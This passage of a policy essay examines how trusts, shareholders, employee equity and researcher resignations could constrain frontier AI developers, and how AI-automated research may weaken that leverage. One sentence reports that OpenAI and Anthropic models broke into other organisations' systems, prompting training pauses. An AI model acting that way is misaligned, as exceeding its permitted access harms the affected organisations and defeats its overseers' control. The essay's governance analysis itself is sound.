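Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep investor pressure from deciding everything. When it was created in 2023, it could choose one of the company's five directors, and it was to choose more as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now elects four of seven. The trust has four trustees and one vacancy. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

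The trust's four-director majority is also weaker than it appears. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors outright. It nominates the fourth, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent before that person can join or leave. If the trust and the founders disagreed over that seat, each side would have three directors of its own choosing.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force shortly before the listing, reports that the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is a director with no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, a deadlock would favour the founders, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of them.

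The trustees could stop a release only indirectly, because they have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to overrule the executives, or replace them with directors who would, and by then the model might already be on sale. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for executives to bring such a decision to the board.

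### How the founders could dissolve it

When Fried and Reiter praised Anthropic's "kill switch" in May 2026, they understood that a supermajority of stockholders could use it, though Anthropic had not published the full details. loops found no such provision in the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, and concluded that it had to be in the trust's own unpublished agreement. In the listed company, as NPR describes it, the procedure runs like this:

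1. All seven founders agree to dissolve the trust. A single refusal is enough to save it.
2. A majority of the shareholders with voting rights also approves. Amazon and Google, whose shares carry no ordinary vote, have no say.
3. The trust loses its right to choose directors, whether or not the trustees object.
4. The founders' special share would then presumably control the election of the whole board, because it carries 50.1 percent of the vote on every seat the trust does not fill.

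The trust's best protection is the requirement that all seven founders agree. If each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of unanimity would be about 21 percent. Their decisions would not be independent, because they have worked together for years and would talk it over, but any founder who thought a model was dangerous could still stop the other six.

If the founders' special share counts in the shareholder vote, this second step is a formality, because that share already carries a majority. If only ordinary shares count, the founders would need other shareholders' support. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, by Lichtenberg's account, or about 1.7 billion together. Anthropic's public benefit fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. At least a third of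 those have no vote, so the founders would start with roughly 15 percent of the ordinary votes.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust with their employees' help, whereas NPR refers to voting shareholders in general. Both could be right if dissolving the trust is one of the limited matters that the employees' special class of stock can vote on.

On either reading, investors no longer control the switch. They can use it only if all seven founders agree, and the founders would gain the most from using it. After the listing, the trustees have more reason to fear the founders than to fear the investors, so Fried and Reiter's case for letting investors discipline guardians hardly applies to Anthropic any more.

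### What the staff own

Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and take away the trust's control. He also expects the share price to fall after any safety decision that hurts profits, which would give investors a reason to complain.

Whether employees would join depends partly on what a delay would cost them. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, and that each of the seven founders holds more than $20 billion. It does not specify whether the $232 billion includes the founders' holdings, which changes the average for other employees by a factor of nearly three.

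| What the $232 billion covers | Left for other staff | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only, without the seven founders | $232 billion | $43.8 million |
| Staff and founders, with each founder's stake at $20 billion | $92 billion | $17.4 million |
| Staff and founders, with each founder's 240 million shares at $88.91 | $83 billion | $15.6 million |

Neither average is a good guide to a typical holding. People who joined early own far more than recent recruits, and a few very large stakes can pull the average well above what most staff have. One of those stakes may belong to Ben Mann. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, but he is not among the seven with the special share. His shares could therefore be in the employees' total even if the other founders' shares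 are not.

In the earlier launch example, an employee would favour a risky release with a stake of $1.14 million or, if more afraid of dying, $5.7 million. Even the lowest average stake is far above both figures, though many employees surely own less than that. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading. For someone with an average stake, that would be worth between $1.6 million and $4.4 million, enough to make quitting or objecting much more affordable, though the other 90 percent would still rise and fall with the share price.

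The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they do, a founder with $20 billion would keep about $4 billion, so a fall in the share price would mostly hurt the causes they support. This weakens their personal financial motive to protect the share price but may create an altruistic one, since a founder who believes the money will save lives could sincerely see a lower share price as harmful to humanity.

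### A promise and a forecast

Dario Amodei responded to such worries before he rang the opening bell. He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. He also said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He argued that the money from the listing made this easier, which is plausible because a company with $117 billion of new cash can better afford to lose some sales.

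Amodei and Tallarita do not directly contradict each other, because Amodei stated an intention and Tallarita described what others could do, perhaps years from now or under different executives. Nobody has yet tried to dissolve the trust, and no shareholder is publicly known to have demanded that Anthropic drop a safety measure. But the legal route Tallarita describes remains open despite Amodei's promise. As a founder, Amodei could make his promise more credible by committing never to vote to dissolve the trust while it is delaying a model on safety grounds.

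The promise also seems to conflict with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Both can be true if Amodei meant finishing the tests on each model and Mowshowitz meant a general slowdown in building more capable ones. A shareholder could accept the first as ordinary care and still oppose the second. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly", and so far the listing has made nearly everyone involved richer.

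### Investors who asked for caution

A few investors have instead pushed for slower development. The best known is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, published the letter. None of the leading developers announced a pause. Tallinn had already paid for his shares, so he had no further money to withhold, and he was asking Anthropic to stop only if its rivals did too.

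Shareholders of listed technology companies have mostly asked for reports. In December 2023, about 21 percent of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. The American union federation AFL-CIO proposed that Apple and Netflix disclose how they use AI and which ethical rules they follow. Its proposals won 37.5 percent of the vote at Apple in February 2024 and about 43 percent at Netflix that June. These votes count as a push toward safety because the backers wanted more disclosure about risk, though the unions were concerned largely with workers' jobs and rights. None of the three proposals passed, and none would have delayed a model.

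OpenAI has no public shareholders to make such proposals. Anthropic has had them for less than a month and has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company. American rules have long required shareholders to own shares for at least a year before putting a proposal on the ballot, so those who bought in the listing will probably have to wait until late 2027. Even then, the founders alone could defeat any proposal. A large vote against the founders might still embarrass the company and encourage trustees who already wanted more testing.

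Shareholders could also press Microsoft about how it uses its large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon about its large stake in Anthropic. Neither company can choose the developer's directors through its stake, so at most, shareholders could hope that Microsoft or Amazon would use its contracts to demand more care.

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by limiting what they will cover. In late 2025, according to press reports, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because they could not buy enough coverage. When insurers withdraw coverage, a company's owners bear more of the loss. This gives the owners a slightly stronger reason to want more testing, although it does not require the company to do any, and it applies at least to harms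 small enough that the company could pay for them.

Some investors have applied pressure through political donations instead. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns OpenAI shares, is a major donor to the super PAC Leading the Future. This pressure probably favours speed. But the firm also has stakes in many other AI companies, so the donation doesn't show what it wanted from OpenAI in particular.

### Reading share prices for a fear of slowing down

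If investors punish caution, a company's shares should fall when its leaders talk about slowing down. This can barely be tested yet. OpenAI is not listed, and Anthropic was still private in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development. He repeated his commitment on the morning Anthropic's shares began trading, so there was no earlier market price for comparison.

Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan gives no cause, so the fall doesn't show how investors judged Amodei's promise or the demands of the hundred or more protesters outside the company's headquarters, who wanted limits on AI that builds better AI. New shares often jump on the first day and then fall back, staff had just gained the right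 to sell, and buyers may have had second thoughts about paying so much for a company that had lost money in its latest quarter.

Price changes are easier to link to revenue news than to talk of a slowdown, because executives usually mention a slowdown alongside other news and listeners may not believe them. When Anthropic's third-quarter sales came out in October, its value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent. Mowshowitz attributed the small size of the drop to traders already knowing about the company's difficulties.

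Even a clear announcement might have no detectable effect on a company's share price. Suppose Anthropic announced a two-month delay to a model and its shares fell 5 percent that day, while other AI shares fell 3 percent. The delay could explain at most about 2 points of the fall. If Anthropic's shares typically moved 4 points more or less than the others in a day, a 2-point gap would be indistinguishable from chance. Researchers would need to average the results of a dozen or more such announcements to learn much, and a company that feared the market's reaction might never make one.

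## Whether threatening to leave still works amid competition and automated research

Resignation has been one of the most believable threats against an AI developer because a researcher who quits takes away work the company still needs, whereas an investor who sells shares takes no money out of the company. But researchers who leave can now choose among several rivals building much the same thing, and AI systems do a growing share of the work for which researchers have been scarce. Both changes may be weakening the threat.

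### What fifty resignations would change

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 50 of them would refuse to work on a model they thought unsafe. A rival of the same size is building a similar model. The pace of research depends on computing power as well as staff, so assume that losing 5 percent of its researchers slows the company by 2.5 percent. A model that would have taken a year then arrives about nine days late.

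| What the 50 do | Company's model | Rival's model | Caution among remaining staff | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the rival | Nine days later | Nine days earlier | Falls at the company, rises at the rival | Little, since it looks like a career move |
| Leave the field | Nine days later | No change | Falls | Possibly a great deal |
| Stay | No change | No change | No change | Little, unless they speak publicly |

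An employee's departure can promote safety by slowing the company and drawing public attention to a danger, but it can also undermine safety by speeding up a rival and removing cautious people from the company.

The effect of joining the rival depends on which company was ahead and by how much. If the two were level, the first dangerous model arrives nine days sooner. If the rival trailed by more than nine days, that model arrives later, because even the faster rival finishes after the leader's original date. But the leader's lead shrinks by about 18 days, which leaves it less time for extra tests.

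The company loses more caution than these delays suggest. While the 50 are on staff, an order that needs 20 researchers picked at random has about a 64 percent chance of reaching someone who will refuse. After they leave, the chance is zero unless their departure persuades others to refuse. Returning it to 64 percent would take about 48 such people among the remaining 950, nearly one for each person who left.

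Cautious researchers tend to work on safety. If 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers left, and 40 of them came from its safety team of 100, the company would lose 40 percent of its safety researchers but only about 1 percent of the others. Its model would arrive about two days late, with far fewer people to test it.

A threat to leave can win extra testing, which actually leaving cannot. A company that would lose nine days if the 50 left the field should be willing to accept up to nine days of extra testing to keep them. If they would join the rival instead, the company would fall 18 days further behind, so it should accept up to 18. When the two companies are level, threatening to join the rival therefore wins the most testing, but it would also do the public the most harm if the staff carried it out. Both threats are weaker if the company can hire replacements quickly.

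### How leaving OpenAI produced Anthropic

The industry's most consequential resignations created a competitor. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also contributed.

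Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. In 2022 Dario Amodei said the company should build models close to the best available but not race ahead of other developers, and it has since become one of the leaders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because one of them has shown that careful development can succeed commercially.

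Some former allies think Anthropic has done more harm by competing than good by setting an example. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, disagrees in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

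Neither man can know what would have happened if the seven had stayed. They might have lost every argument with Altman, but they might also have given OpenAI's board senior people inside the company who could run it without him, which the board lacked in November 2023. The directors looked for such people that weekend and approached Anthropic's leaders.

Anthropic's founding made later threats to leave OpenAI more believable. A safety researcher who quit in 2020 had few places to continue the same work with comparable computing power. By June 2026, OpenAI's staff could warn executives that colleagues upset by Greg Brockman's political donations might move to Anthropic. That threat is probably part of the reason Brockman backed down.

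But when cautious people move to the company they trust most, the less careful companies have fewer objectors. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's safety talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He decided that the benefits of working there outweighed the harm of adding to this concentration.

### The departures of 2024

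OpenAI replaced some of the people it lost to Anthropic with others who worried about AI, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. This is evidence against the common fear that less careful people always replace those who leave. But Leike and Kokotajlo had both left by the end of May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team working on controlling superhuman AI alongside Leike, also left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

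In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI at OpenAI remained. He said the others had given up one by one. If so, they left without first setting terms the company could meet, and OpenAI had no reason to concede anything to keep them.

After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, Sutskever founded a new AI company, and Kokotajlo turned to forecasting and public warnings. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Their departures did not stop a major release, although outsiders cannot tell whether they delayed one.

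### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so Anthropic lost someone who made models more capable rather than someone who tested them. He also left the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

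Coxon accused both companies of racing toward AI that could improve itself. He wrote that OpenAI staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but thought they had to build such AI first because no rival would be as responsible.

When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and spoke out, his stock options were two months from vesting, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up that money makes greed an unlikely motive and may have made others more willing to listen. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

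Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

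The resignation seems to have changed how openly they spoke, but Coxon probably did not change either of their minds. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that Hubinger, his former manager, had worked on these problems for almost a decade. Their support also made Coxon more credible, since Anthropic could not easily dismiss him as an outsider to its thinking.

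An effect on the pace of development is much harder to find. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, but partly attributes the surge to calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had nevertheless begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, and Coxon joined the protest outside its headquarters that day.

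One resignation reached so many people that 50 could hardly have reached 50 times as many. Cautious staff who want publicity therefore have much less reason to leave in large numbers than to have one or two of them resign loudly. But every departure makes the company less cautious.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, to join the outside evaluator METR. His move avoids much of the downside in the example, because no rival gains a researcher and the public gains someone who knows what to look for. Benton argues that there will be little political will to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what happens inside the companies.

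David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work as carefully as nuclear plants do. OpenAI looks for problems after release and improves its safeguards in response. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Three other OpenAI safety staff lost their jobs at about the same time, but no report connects his resignation to those dismissals.

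OpenAI's growth has made it easier for the company to absorb a small group's threat to leave, unless the group's members do work that few others can. The company had 770 staff in November 2023 and roughly 10,500 by a 2026 estimate, so fifty people have gone from more than 6 percent of the company to less than half a percent. At most about 7 percent of current staff took part in the revolt that brought Altman back, and Robinson said that three and a half years made him one of the company's longest-serving employees.

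### Bengio's call to leave, and the case for staying

Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, addressed his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026) to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doubts that governments will regulate in time, and he rejects each company's belief that it must win because its rivals are worse.

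Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He wants those who leave to join non-profits such as LawZero, which he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting for his own organisation, though he presumably believed the argument when he founded it.

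His letter is most persuasive about people whose safety work removes obstacles to a launch. If a researcher finds a way to run a month of tests in a week, the company can use the three weeks saved to test more or to release earlier. Under heavy competition it may well release earlier, in which case the researcher's work has made testing faster without making the company more careful.

People who stay have several answers. Carlsmith made some of them a year before Bengio's letter, and his version carries weight because he concedes so much. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic itself could cause the disaster. He joined anyway, for reasons that do not depend on trusting the company:

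- A pause mostly buys time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that research.
- AI companies can measure dangers, share credible evidence of them and support regulation in ways that outsiders cannot.
- One person's work can do good even inside an organisation that does harm overall.

The second reason is the strongest reply to Bengio, because evidence from inside the companies also helps outsiders who want to restrain them. This reply is weaker if employees cannot speak. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to do so before he started, and agreed to seek Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there. He wrote that he would consider it a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write publicly as much as he wanted. Stating such a condition in advance gives an employer something to lose by breaking it, which a sudden resignation does not.

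Benton describes another common answer among former colleagues, that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places. This argument is weaker than it seems, because employees who are easy to replace do little to slow the company by leaving but also do little to protect the public by staying. Employees who are hard to replace have more effect either way. Their decision to stay or leave should depend on whether their work adds more to safety or to speed, and whether they would actually refuse to do something.

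Coxon doubted that many would. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which colleagues accept the race and try only to do their own work safely. Hubinger and Marks are partial counterexamples, since they publicly criticised Anthropic's position and kept their jobs. But neither is publicly known to have told the company what would make them quit.

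### When AI does more of the research

All these arguments depend on the company needing the people who might leave. That was easy to believe when researchers wrote the code and ran the experiments themselves. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic now states in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic defines that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

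That judgement rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much the company still relies on its staff.

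*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of public models. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long people took to finish it. In its original results, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, a pace that would multiply it by eight in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

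Models have done less well at work without a checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers have more trouble using it when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time, as Newsroom America notes. Choosing what to research next is an example.

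These findings are compatible, because AI can double the pace of research by doing the engineering quickly while people still choose what to try and judge whether it worked. In that case some staff lose leverage and others gain it. Suppose a project takes 80 days of engineering, followed by 20 days of judgement by research leads, and that AI can do either part ten times faster. Suppose also that if people still do a part, losing half of them doubles the time it takes.

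| Who does the work | Everyone stays | Half the engineers leave | Half the research leads leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 days | 180 days | 120 days |
| AI does the engineering | 28 days | 28 days | 48 days |
| AI does everything | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |

In the first row, the engineers' threat to leave is stronger than the research leads'. Once AI does the engineers' work, they can all leave without delaying the project, while losing half the research leads makes it take 71 percent longer instead of 20 percent. The leads lose this leverage when AI can also judge research. In real projects the roles overlap, since engineers check the AI's work and leads write code, but the leading companies are probably somewhere between the first two rows.

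Public safety does not necessarily improve when power passes to a few experts. A company that needs only three people for a reckless project is much less likely to face a refusal than one that needs 20, and it can afford to reward each of them more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that elite researchers can already get very high pay and considerable freedom to discuss their work and their competitors in public.

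On the other hand, Hart and Zingales's theory implies that experts are more willing to act on their conscience when their refusal would stop a project. If Marks is right that senior staff worry most, the people who keep leverage may be unusually cautious. They are also likely to own some of the largest stakes in their companies.

Even before automation replaces employees, it could also weaken their leverage by leaving them unaware of problems they might have threatened to quit over. Employees have often been the first to learn of a danger because they ran the tests. If AI agents run most of the tests and summarise the results, fewer people will see the details, and a poor summary could hide a problem from everyone else.

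All this gives staff a reason to use their leverage soon and to ask for things that would outlast it. A promise to consult researchers before each release is worth little once the company no longer needs them, but permanent access for outside auditors, or a law requiring it, would remain in place.

### Whether wealth makes it easier to leave

Anthropic's listing gave many researchers the means to quit. Staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day, worth about $1.6 million at the lowest estimate of the average stake. Cash lets employees leave because it replaces their salary, but they forfeit unvested shares if they go, which gives them a reason to stay. Vested shares don't replace a salary and aren't forfeited, but their owners have a reason to want a high share price even after quitting.

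That last reason is fairly weak for a single critic. Someone left with $14 million in vested shares would lose $140,000 if a resignation letter lowered the share price by 1 percent, and very few letters would lower it that much. The loss would be much larger for staff who wanted the company to abandon a profitable model, because they would be asking it to give up revenue.

Carlsmith accepted equity despite this conflict of interest. He wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, and he counted freedom and flexibility among the benefits of the money. In the comments on his essay, an Anthropic employee said they had never thought about the value of their equity when arguing internally for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions. The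 studies of executives' pay in other industries give some support to the second view.

Plans to give the money away may strengthen employees' tie to the share price. According to an employee in the same discussion, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, up to half of their equity. Suppose an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half. If the company matches in shares, charities will receive $20 million in total. A 10 percent fall in the price would then cost the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million. An employee who cares little about personal wealth could still worry a great deal about the charities' loss.

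Wealth also makes a resignation harder to interpret. Coxon's warning was more convincing because he left before his options vested. A colleague who quits with several million dollars may be protesting, retiring or starting a company, and even a sincere protester will have given up less. Anthropic can respond by granting the people it most wants to keep new shares that vest over several years, which would renew their financial reason to stay just as they could afford to leave.
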